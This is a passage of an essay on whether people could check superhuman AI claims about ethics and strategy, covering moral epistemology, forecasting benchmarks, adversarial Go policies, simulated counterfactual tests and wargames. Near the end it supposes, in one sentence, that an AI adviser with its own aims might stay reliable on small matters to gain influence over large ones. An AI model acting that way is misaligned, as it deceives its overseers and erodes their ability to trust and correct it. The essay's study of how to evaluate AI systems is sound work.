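The same problem would arise today if people marked the answers of an AI system whose moral judgements were better than ours. When a model and a simulator disagree about a formation energy, chemists can check by measuring the heat. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could test a moral claim in this way, and some think there is nothing to measure.

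### A proton and a burning cat

The best-known reason for doubt comes from *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977). Harman compares two observations. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which fast particles leave visible trails, and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately thinks, "That's wrong."

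Harman's point is about what explains the two judgements. Both depend on what the observer already believes, but he accepts that this is true of all observation.

We can reasonably explain why the physicist thought of a proton by assuming that there was one. The proton caused the trail, which reflected light into the physicist's eye. If the physicist's expectations could explain the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would be no evidence for one. To explain the observer's thought that burning the cat was wrong, we need the children, the fire and the observer's moral upbringing. Saying that the act really was wrong seems to add nothing to the explanation.

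If Harman is right, a moral observation cannot settle a dispute about values, because people would make the same observation whichever side was right. Testers could learn a great deal about people by collecting a million more human reactions to a disputed case, but they would gain no evidence about which answer was true.

Harman compared ethics with mathematics, since nobody can see a number or a moral principle. Physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly, but they never seem to need moral principles for this.

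### Do moral facts explain anything?

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people use moral facts to explain things all the time. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) sets out several of his examples. In one, Hitler's moral depravity helps explain what he did. In another, Sturgeon considers slavery in North America much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America. He argues that its badness helps explain why widespread opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and mainly in Britain, France and the parts of North America that spoke their languages.

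Sturgeon tests whether a fact matters to an explanation by imagining that the fact had been different, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 6 Sturgeon, “Moral Explanations”* (2009). If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and nobody would have thought it wrong. The wrongness therefore made a difference to the judgement.

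Harman might say that this changes too much, and that we should imagine the same children, the same cat and the same fire, and suppose only that the act was not wrong. Sturgeon granted that people would then still judge it wrong. Moral facts fail this version of the test, but it supposes that our basic moral assumptions are wildly mistaken. Protons would fail an equivalent test, because a physicist with equally mistaken assumptions would still "see" a proton that was not there.

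Harman returned to the dispute in 1986, in *Moral Explanations of Natural Facts*, and asked for a believable account of how the wrongness of an act could affect what anybody thinks about it. Physicists can give such an account for the proton, tracing each step from the particle to the eye. A related worry, also found in the MIT handout, is that the natural facts seem to provide the whole explanation. The suffering that slavery caused could explain the opposition to it, whether or not we add that it was wrong. Sturgeon answered that the moral and natural facts cannot be separated so neatly, because Hitler's beliefs and desires were what made him depraved.

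Judith Jarvis Thomson has defended a different reply, which rejects the assumption that evidence for a claim must be something the claim explains. MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005) calls this assumption "Harman's thesis". It looks too strict, since dark clouds in the morning are evidence of rain in the afternoon even though the rain does not explain the clouds. A cat's pain could similarly be evidence that an act is wrong. But people learned to connect clouds with rain by observing the rain itself, and nobody has a separate way of detecting wrongness to check whether it is connected to pain.

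Sturgeon's reply gives some reason to doubt that ethics is uniquely badly off, but it gives no way to decide between conflicting moral views. Suppose a system condemns a common way of keeping chickens that most people accept. Its supporters can say that if the practice were not wrong, the chickens would suffer less and the system would not have condemned it. The majority can say that if the practice were not acceptable, it would be crueller and they would have objected. Both explanations pass Sturgeon's test because each side takes its own moral assumptions for granted.

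### Moral facts as natural facts

Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain anything we observe about a particular American, but we can have evidence for them because we can define them in terms of facts about individual Americans. If we could define moral facts in terms of natural facts in a similar way, observations could support them too.

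Railton (1986) defends a view of this kind in *Moral Realism*, holding that moral inquiry is "of a piece with empirical inquiry". He points out that science relies on values too, since no amount of experience can force someone to accept a theory regardless of what they want from their beliefs. A belief can still be well founded if a reliable process produced it, even if reason compels no one to accept it.

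Railton holds, roughly, that an arrangement is right if fully informed people would approve of it while counting everyone's interests equally. Societies that neglect some people's interests tend to produce discontent, which testers can observe. Discontent is an unreliable sign of neglect, because people may be too frightened to protest or may riot over a fair reform, but testers could combine it with better measures of how people fare.

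The argument is weakest where it moves from people's interests to what is right. Harman describes a surgeon with five dying patients who each need a different organ, and a healthy man whose organs would save them all. Killing him would serve five people's interests and harm one person's, but nearly everyone judges it wrong. If a system recommended the operation, we could not tell from perfect measurements of everyone's interests whether the system or our judgement was mistaken. The measurements would help only people who already agreed on how interests determine what is right.

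### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually deal with a case like Room 306 by a method that John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called reflective equilibrium. They start from considered judgements, the ones people make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that fit these judgements, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they hold less firmly.

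The principle that it is better to save five people than one fits Harman's other case, in which an emergency room doctor can treat either one badly injured patient or five with less serious injuries, but it does not fit Room 306. Most people would revise the principle, perhaps by adding that doctors may not kill one patient to supply organs to others. They would then try the new principle on further cases, and continue until their principles and judgements agree.

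A system could use this method to defend a surprising claim by showing that it follows from principles people hold more firmly than the judgement it contradicts. People do change their minds this way, and they can see that an argument works even if they couldn't have thought of it themselves.

Richard Brandt pressed the usual objection, that fitting beliefs together doesn't make the ones people started with any more credible. If the starting judgements are prejudices, the result may be a coherent set of prejudices, just as a simulator and its copy agree perfectly even where the simulator is wrong.

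Norman Daniels answered this objection in 1979. He argued for a wider equilibrium that also includes background theories, such as theories of what people are like and what role morality plays in society. These theories should rest at least partly on different moral judgements from the ones the principles must fit. This is much like requiring an umpire to be independent of the simulator, and it rules out the most obvious circular reasoning. But using a different set of someone's moral judgements will not remove a bias that all of them share.

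Daniels also thought it premature to demand proof that considered judgements are reliable. Scientists trust observations partly because they can explain how observers detect things, and that explanation took a long time to develop. Someone might later develop a similar explanation for considered judgements in ethics. This is a fair defence of continuing to use the method, but until that explanation exists, testers cannot say how often considered judgements are right.

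The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists in the debate over slavery, because white abolitionists and slaveholders shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises.

### The parts that facts can settle

Some of the slaveholders' premises were claims of fact that events contradicted. In Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson recalls their claim that slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved.

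This evidence meets every standard for an umpire. It would have looked different if the slaveholders had been right, and it did not depend on what they or the abolitionists thought. But it refuted only one argument for slavery. A slaveholder who believed that God had ordained slavery could have admitted that slaves were miserable without changing any of his other views.

Most moral disputes mix the two kinds of question. Suppose a lower speed limit would save 100 lives a year and add 50 million hours to drivers' journeys. That is 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, for each life saved, spread across many very short delays. Two systems predict both numbers correctly, but one recommends the limit and the other opposes it. Traffic records can confirm the predictions, but they cannot show whether saving the lives justifies the delays.

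A system could therefore prove that it predicts consequences better than any human, and following its advice might prevent many moral mistakes. But its record of predictions would be weak evidence about how it weighs those consequences. A system could forecast every effect of a policy perfectly and still give no weight to some of the people affected.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill thought people could also test values by living according to them. He called such trials "experiments in living" in *On Liberty* (1859). Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) treats Mill's own life as the main example.

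Mill's father brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that only pleasure and the absence of pain were good. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. Poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him out of it. Mill came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that a life needs feeling and imagination as well as calculation. Anderson reads Mill's experience as evidence against Bentham's theory and for Mill's own.

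Calling the experiment a failure already requires values. That is a weaker objection here than it looks, because Bentham also thought misery was bad. As with measurements and simulations, a shared assumption does no harm if it is correct.

The evidence also has more ordinary faults. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal this kind of experiment is. Mill's experiment had one subject, and overwork or a severe upbringing might explain his depression just as well as a false theory of the good would. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, quotes Mill's own warning that people's experience may be too narrow or that they may have misinterpreted it.

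Anderson's later work is about whole societies and builds on John Dewey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey gave up the search for a supreme ethical principle and looked for a method of improving value judgements. In the interview, Anderson compares this with medicine, where researchers run double-blind trials because wishful thinking would otherwise distort their results. Moral inquiry, on this comparison, needs similar protection against the biases of powerful people. Its results would then deserve more confidence, though they would not necessarily be true.

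One of Anderson's examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, who believed that slavery violated people's rights but proposed to end it gradually, leaving many people enslaved for decades. He feared that immediate emancipation would wreck the economy and ruin the slaveholders. But he wanted women's rights recognised without delay. Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias.

As a protection, Anderson recommends letting the people who live under a rule contest it, through protest and disruption as well as argument. After abolition, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labour. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that freed people's demands led to greater freedom in each place than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have established. Freed people's participation also partly corrected racist beliefs about them.

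Anderson can treat this resistance as direct evidence because she holds that right and wrong depend on what everyone could accept together. When hundreds of thousands of people refuse to accept a rule, they show that it fails this standard. But hundreds of thousands of men also fought for the Confederacy, partly because they would not accept abolition. We have to make a moral judgement about whose objection is reasonable before we can count the slaves' refusal and discount the Confederates'. That judgement is easy here, but a superhuman claim might concern a case where it is hard.

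Some claims also have no suitable test subjects. Animals cannot help interpret an experiment, and people born two centuries from now cannot object to what we do today.

### Endorsement after the fact

Almost everyone now agrees with the imaginary machine of 1700 that slavery is wrong. So testers could perhaps adopt a system's moral claim provisionally and see whether informed people come to endorse it.

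People may endorse a wrong claim because someone persuaded them well. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be right or wrong. If informed people eventually endorse 80% of correct claims and 40% of incorrect ones, their endorsement raises the probability that the claim is right from 50% to 67%. If a very persuasive system can get them to endorse 90% of correct claims and 80% of incorrect ones, their endorsement raises that probability only to 53%.

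Testers can measure some of the system's persuasive effect by asking it to argue for a claim with one group of people and against it with another. If each group endorses the side it heard, that endorsement is not evidence that the side is correct. If both groups reach the same view, persuasion by the system is a less likely explanation, although both groups may still share the prejudices of their time.

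In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Slaves in many civilisations periodically attacked the institution, but a lasting and successful campaign against it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread to the rest of the world. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns to have begun independently.

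If Brown is right, today's agreement is weaker evidence than the number of people who share it suggests, because much of it has a common source. His account is also a problem for Sturgeon's explanation of the movement, since slavery had been terrible in many places where no such campaign arose. But a belief that arose by accident can still be true. Many scientific discoveries depended on luck, and other scientists could later check them by methods that didn't depend on it.

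### What "more accurate" would mean

Whether any of these umpires could work depends on what moral claims are about, which is the subject of metaethics.

| View | What a more accurate system would get right | Possible umpire |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism, such as Railton's | Moral facts that are also natural facts | Observation, once people know which natural facts matter |
| Dworkin's view | The answers to moral questions | Further moral argument |
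| Constructivism | What people would accept under specified conditions | An attempt to create those conditions |
| Moderate nihilism | Nothing, because moral judgements express feelings or commands | None |
| Extreme nihilism | That nothing is right or wrong | None for choosing between moral codes |

Realists can make the best sense of a superhuman moral claim. Railton thinks that current moralities could be wrong in quite general ways, so a system could in principle be right about morality where everyone alive is wrong. Even then, people might not be able to tell that it was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* explains that the central kind of moral scepticism is doubt about moral knowledge, which someone can have while believing that there are moral truths.

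In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, Ronald Dworkin rejects the demand for an outside test. He argues that philosophers do not need a non-moral argument to show that moral judgements can be true, and that the real question is which of them are. On this view, Harman's missing explanation matters little, because only moral reasons can support a moral claim. It also means that testers who disagree with a system can only keep arguing.

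Constructivists think that a suitable procedure makes a moral claim correct, so they can treat reflective equilibrium or agreement as more than evidence of correctness. Testers could therefore ask a system to predict what 200 people will conclude after deliberating about a question for six months, and compare its accuracy with that of human experts. The real group would still be an imperfect reference, because its members would be less informed and less patient than the theory's ideal deliberators. People who disagree about the right procedure will also disagree about what the result shows.

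For the nihilists Harman describes, the question mostly disappears. A moderate nihilist can still prefer a system that is consistent and knows the facts, but cannot call its values more accurate. There are positions in between. According to *Dewey's moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010), Dewey held that value judgements can be true or false in a practical sense, though he did not believe in special moral facts. Harman later compared moralities to languages, which are real although none is the correct one.

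No measurement can show which of these views is right, so testers would have to settle a philosophical question before interpreting their results. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, observed in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that philosophical debates can go on indefinitely, because someone may always find another argument.

### Checking an AI system's philosophy

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) considers what this problem means for the hope that AI systems will do some of the research needed to make AI safe. He calls work "conceptual research" if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, without seeing the answer afterwards. Philosophy is one of his main examples.

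A claim is superhuman in this sense if people cannot check it, regardless of how hard it was to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it does not count as superhuman because physicists could test its predictions. Moral claims are difficult because they often cannot be tested in this way, even when anyone can understand them.

Carlsmith thinks human judgement gives some signal about philosophy but has a weak record, with disagreements that persist for centuries. Philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about the answers to the big questions. That agreement may be enough for Carlsmith's purpose, which is to get AI systems to produce work as good as the best human work. It is less useful for recognising better work, because that work would be judged against the experts' own opinion of what is good.

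He also suggests rehearsals in which researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who cannot spot them, and see whether help from AI systems improves those people's judgement. This would be a real test of the help, because the researchers would know the answers. But they can plant only mistakes they already recognise. In 1700, for example, few researchers would have thought to include an argument for slavery.

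## Could anything test a superhuman claim about strategy?

A strategic claim is easier to test than a moral one because actions have outcomes. If an AI system advises a general to attack from the north, people can wait and see who wins. They still have to agree on which outcomes are good, but for many strategic questions they already do.

An outcome can test strategic advice if bad advice would probably have led to a different outcome. Games come closest to meeting this condition, and decisions that a country makes only once are furthest from it.

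### Winning against expert opinion

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it played a type of move on the fifth line from the edge that players learn to play only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, as saying that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

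A panel of experts would have marked move 37 as an error, but the rules of Go determine who has won regardless of what experts think. The win does not prove that the move was good, since a player can win in spite of a bad move. To test the move itself, testers could play many games from the same position, with and without it.

Winning also settled an argument about bet sizes in poker. The program Libratus sometimes bet about $10,000 to win a pot of only $100 or $200. Strong players had long avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. In 2017 Libratus beat top professionals, even though the researchers showed them the cards it had held at the end of each day. Its developer Noam Brown says that large bets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

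A win shows only that a strategy works against the opponents who were playing. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. As Germany, it built mainly ships, which left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely effective because most French players did not see a German navy as a threat and did not attack. The same opening might lose against players who had learned to attack.

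### Opponents who play differently

The Go program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and it became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent purely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although training it took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It played so oddly that amateurs could beat it. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so no single ranking describes all three.

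Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: extra training on the kind of position that KataGo had been losing, nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and a different type of neural network. The first two worked well against attacks the program had already met, but none withstood newly trained opponents. One new opponent, trained using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the nine-round defence, won 81% of its games against the final defender. It did less well when the defender had more time to search.

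KataGo's developer explains in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* that these positions are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them. Self-play, like any test with shared errors, also fails to reveal a mistake when both players misjudge a position in the same way, because neither exploits it.

The same problem is worse in war or business, because a rival can look for the situations that an adviser handles badly. A weather forecaster has no such rival, so a random sample of past cases can give a fair estimate of a weather model's accuracy. The same kind of sample can greatly overestimate how well a strategist will do against a determined enemy.

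### How good are AI forecasters?

Outside games, forecasting tournaments provide the clearest records. Entrants give probabilities for events such as an election result, and the organisers later score them against what happened, often by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. An entrant who disagrees with every expert and is right therefore gets full credit.

AI systems now perform about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically level with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a large public tournament, for the first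 time, and others came second and fifth.

It is less certain whether AI forecasts better than the best humans. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because its business is superforecasting, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, considers tournament wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head comparisons.

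Copying also does very well in these tests. For some ForecastBench questions, entrants see the current price on a prediction market, which works as a probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and found that none was reliably better than a forecaster who repeated the price. A copier scores well because the market is accurate, but its score is no evidence of superhuman judgement, and it could not help anyone find the cases where the market is wrong.

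The records also mostly cover short-term questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the questions with known answers are skewed towards those that resolve soonest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one system whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system put the chance at 7%. Nobody can score that forecast for years, and even then one outcome will provide little evidence of its accuracy. If infections have not halved, the result will fit a forecast of 20% nearly as well as one of 7%.

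### The option nobody took

Advice is a claim about what an action will change. Suppose an adviser tells a city to ban cars from its centre and predicts that shop sales will rise by 3%. The city does so, and sales rise by 3%. The forecast was correct, but if sales would have risen by 5% without the ban, the ban hurt sales. The adviser's score for accuracy would be the same whether the ban helped or hurt sales, because nobody observes the city without the ban.

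Tournament organisers can ask conditional questions, such as how much sales will rise if the city bans cars. If the city decides against a ban, the forecast can't be scored. If it goes ahead, the answer may reflect the reasons for the decision. For example, if only cities with thriving centres ban cars, sales will tend to rise after a ban whether or not the ban helps.

AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. Experts the blog's author spoke to expected AI to improve gradually at conditional questions, but thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

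People also find it hard to judge alternatives. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and reasoned in self-serving ways about what would have happened in other circumstances. An expert whose forecast fails can always say it nearly came true, and nobody can rerun history to check.

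### Rerunning history in a game

Intelligence analysts often draw lessons from failures by claiming that a different action would have worked. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, tried to measure how accurate such claims are. Its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that researchers had hardly ever done this. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered a team in the programme. The team considered questions like what would have happened if Hitler had been born a girl, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

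Nobody can rerun history to score a claim about what would have happened if an event had gone differently. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, including Civilization V, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. The organisers could change an event in the game, run it again and compare the result with the predictions.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, do the same with AI forecasters and Freeciv, a free game of the same type:

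1. They stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report on each civilisation's cities, money, technology and so on.
2. They copy the saved game and change one thing. In their trials, they either made one civilisation a republic or gave it 500 extra gold.
3. They ask for predictions about the changed game, such as how many cities a civilisation will have on turn 240.
4. They run the changed game and score the predictions against it.

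They could also run each version many times with different random events to see how likely each outcome was, whereas real history gives only one outcome.

This supplies the missing alternative by making a simulator the reference again. If the game's designers gave republics a larger boost to trade than real republics enjoyed, a forecaster who understood real republics would lose points. IARPA's summary credits FOCUS with helping analysts work out correctly how history would have gone, but the scores can support that claim only to the extent that the simulations resemble history.

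There is some evidence that the skills overlap. Lee and colleagues compared 30 AI models' scores on ordinary Freeciv forecasts with their scores on real events and found a rank correlation of 0.43. This is moderate, and part of it may exist because some models are better at most things. It also does not cover the changed games, since there are no real scores to compare them with. Lee and colleagues warn that Freeciv is simplified and that its computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to human opponents. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another set of tests based on Freeciv, states that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

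Astral Codex Ten makes a more modest case for the method. Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game, but the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions might be similar in the two settings. If so, a system that answers both kinds of question equally well in Freeciv has passed a useful first test.

### Wargames

A wargame has the same weakness, because its designer decides what each action leads to. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games, some with a deadline. On each turn, both sides secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

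Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three that had a deadline. Three games of each kind is a small sample, but GPT-5.2's win rate against both rivals rose from zero without a deadline to 75% with one. A tester would reach opposite conclusions about which model was the better strategist depending on which version of the game they used.

Payne argues that GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games invited attack, and that this challenges some theories of deterrence. But under the game's rules, whichever side escalates further on a turn gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game. So a player who holds back loses territory largely because of how Payne wrote the rules. In a real crisis, holding back might calm the other side or bring in allies.

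Payne thinks such simulations are a powerful tool if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Calibration would make the players more realistic, but it would not show which strategy is best, and a strategist who reasoned better than humans would look badly calibrated. Researchers also cannot calibrate the outcomes, because no crisis between great powers has ever led to the use of nuclear weapons.

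The way researchers present a game may also affect its results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) puts nine language models in the same crisis and varies only the language of the instructions. If a model recommends a launch in one language and restraint in another, at least one of those recommendations does not come from the strategic situation.

Wargames are better at finding weaknesses than at proving a plan will work. If the team playing the enemy finds an easy way to block a supply route, the planners can check on a real map whether the route is exposed. Even if that team finds nothing, the real enemy may still think of something the team missed.

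### Trials and natural experiments

Randomised trials can estimate what would have happened under the option not taken, without a simulator. Suppose an adviser recommends a job-training scheme, and a government introduces it in 100 towns chosen at random from 200. The other 100 towns show roughly what would have happened without it. In a natural experiment, something other than the researchers determines who is affected. If a law applies only to firms with at least 50 employees, researchers can compare firms just above and just below the limit, though they have to argue that the two groups are otherwise alike.

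AI systems can build a record on questions of this kind by predicting the results of trials before anyone publishes them. Such a record supports their advice better than a record of ordinary forecasts does, because each trial measures the effect of an action. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social-science experiments, according to the references of *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026).

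Testers can also assign advisers at random. A bank with 200 branches could have a random half follow an AI system and the rest follow their usual managers, then compare profits without needing to know which decision was right in any particular case.

These methods work for actions that people can repeat in many places. They are less reliable when a policy's effects change with its scale. For example, a training scheme in 100 towns may help its graduates take jobs from people in other towns, but that advantage disappears if every town has a scheme. Random assignment also cannot test a decision to join a war, because no government can choose by lot which wars to join.

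### Telling a 60% adviser from a 50% one

Detecting a modest advantage takes many decisions, even when every result is clear. Suppose an adviser repeatedly chooses between two options, and people can later tell which was better. A useless adviser is right 50% of the time, and a good one 60%. Testers call the adviser good if more than about 55% of its choices are right.

| Decisions | Right choices needed | Chance that a 50% adviser passes | Chance that a 60% adviser fails |
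|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 6 | 38% | 37% |
| 100 | 56 | 14% | 18% |
| 270 | 149 | 5% | 5% |

A company that prices thousands of products could collect 270 results in a day, but a government that makes one major decision a month would need more than 22 years.

If the decision happens only once, the result is nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be the good one or the useless one. A right choice raises the probability that it is the good one from 50% to 55%, and a wrong choice lowers it to 44%. People may not get even this much evidence from a unique decision, because they never see how the other option would have turned out.

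It takes fewer decisions to identify a much better adviser. With a pass mark of ten, thirteen decisions are enough to tell a 90% adviser from a 50% one about as reliably. People might therefore be able to confirm quickly that a system was superhuman by a wide margin, provided they could judge the results.

The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent. If 270 recommendations all depend on the same belief about inflation, they count as far fewer than 270 independent decisions, just as AI judges that share errors count as fewer judges. Forecasts of AI progress may have had a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress year after year. Some experts regard this as one large mistake that affected many related forecasts.

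### From small matters to large ones

Strategic advice matters most where direct evidence is weakest, such as in deciding whether to go to war. People who want to use an AI system for such decisions have to rely mainly on its record in smaller matters, and they can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give that record.

One argument for relying on it is that the same skills help with forecasting and with large decisions, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, weighing conflicting evidence and avoiding overconfidence. Forecasting skill also seems to carry over to somewhat longer periods. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

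A government that ignores the AI system will follow human advisers, who have not proved themselves on unique decisions either and may have worse records on ordinary questions. If the system has the better record wherever advice can be checked, it is odd to prefer the humans on unique decisions, where nobody can check it, unless there is some reason to think the system is worse at those.

Critics can offer several such reasons, one being that large decisions often arise when familiar patterns have broken down. The full title of *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) states that more capable language models "make worse forecasts when it matters most". Lee and colleagues describe one of its results from Freeciv, where forecasters had to name an amount of money that a civilisation had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the longest-range forecasts, the civilisation fell below that amount about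 half the time, an error that a record on routine questions would not have revealed.

KataGo built its excellent record in ordinary positions, and the new opponents exploited this by deliberately leading it into unusual ones. An adviser with its own aims also has a reason to be reliable in small matters, because that would gain it influence over large ones.

A good average record is also not enough for every decision. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players would do better on average if they copied Diplodocus's risky opening, but he dislikes throwing away a game he might have won. Losing a few games matters little to someone who plays hundreds, but a country that follows the same kind of advice into a war may not get another chance. It needs to know how likely the worst outcomes are and how bad they would be. These outcomes are rare, and a record in small matters contains few of them.

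Past accuracy sometimes favours neither side of a dispute. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers to humanity, along with some questions that would resolve within a few years. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 of these short-term questions and found them about equally accurate. Their records therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

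People can test parts of a large claim by splitting it into smaller ones. Suppose a system recommends a blockade because it expects two neighbouring countries to join within a month, fuel prices in the target country to double by spring, and its government then to negotiate. The first two predictions can fail while there is still time to stop. If they come true, they lend some support to the system's account of the situation. The last step, from high prices to negotiation, may still be wrong, and so may the belief that the government would not have negotiated without a blockade. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that forecasting tournaments were still at least two-thirds short of being able to guide policy with precision. Forecasters have become much better since then, but most of what they can prove is still about short-term questions with clear answers.
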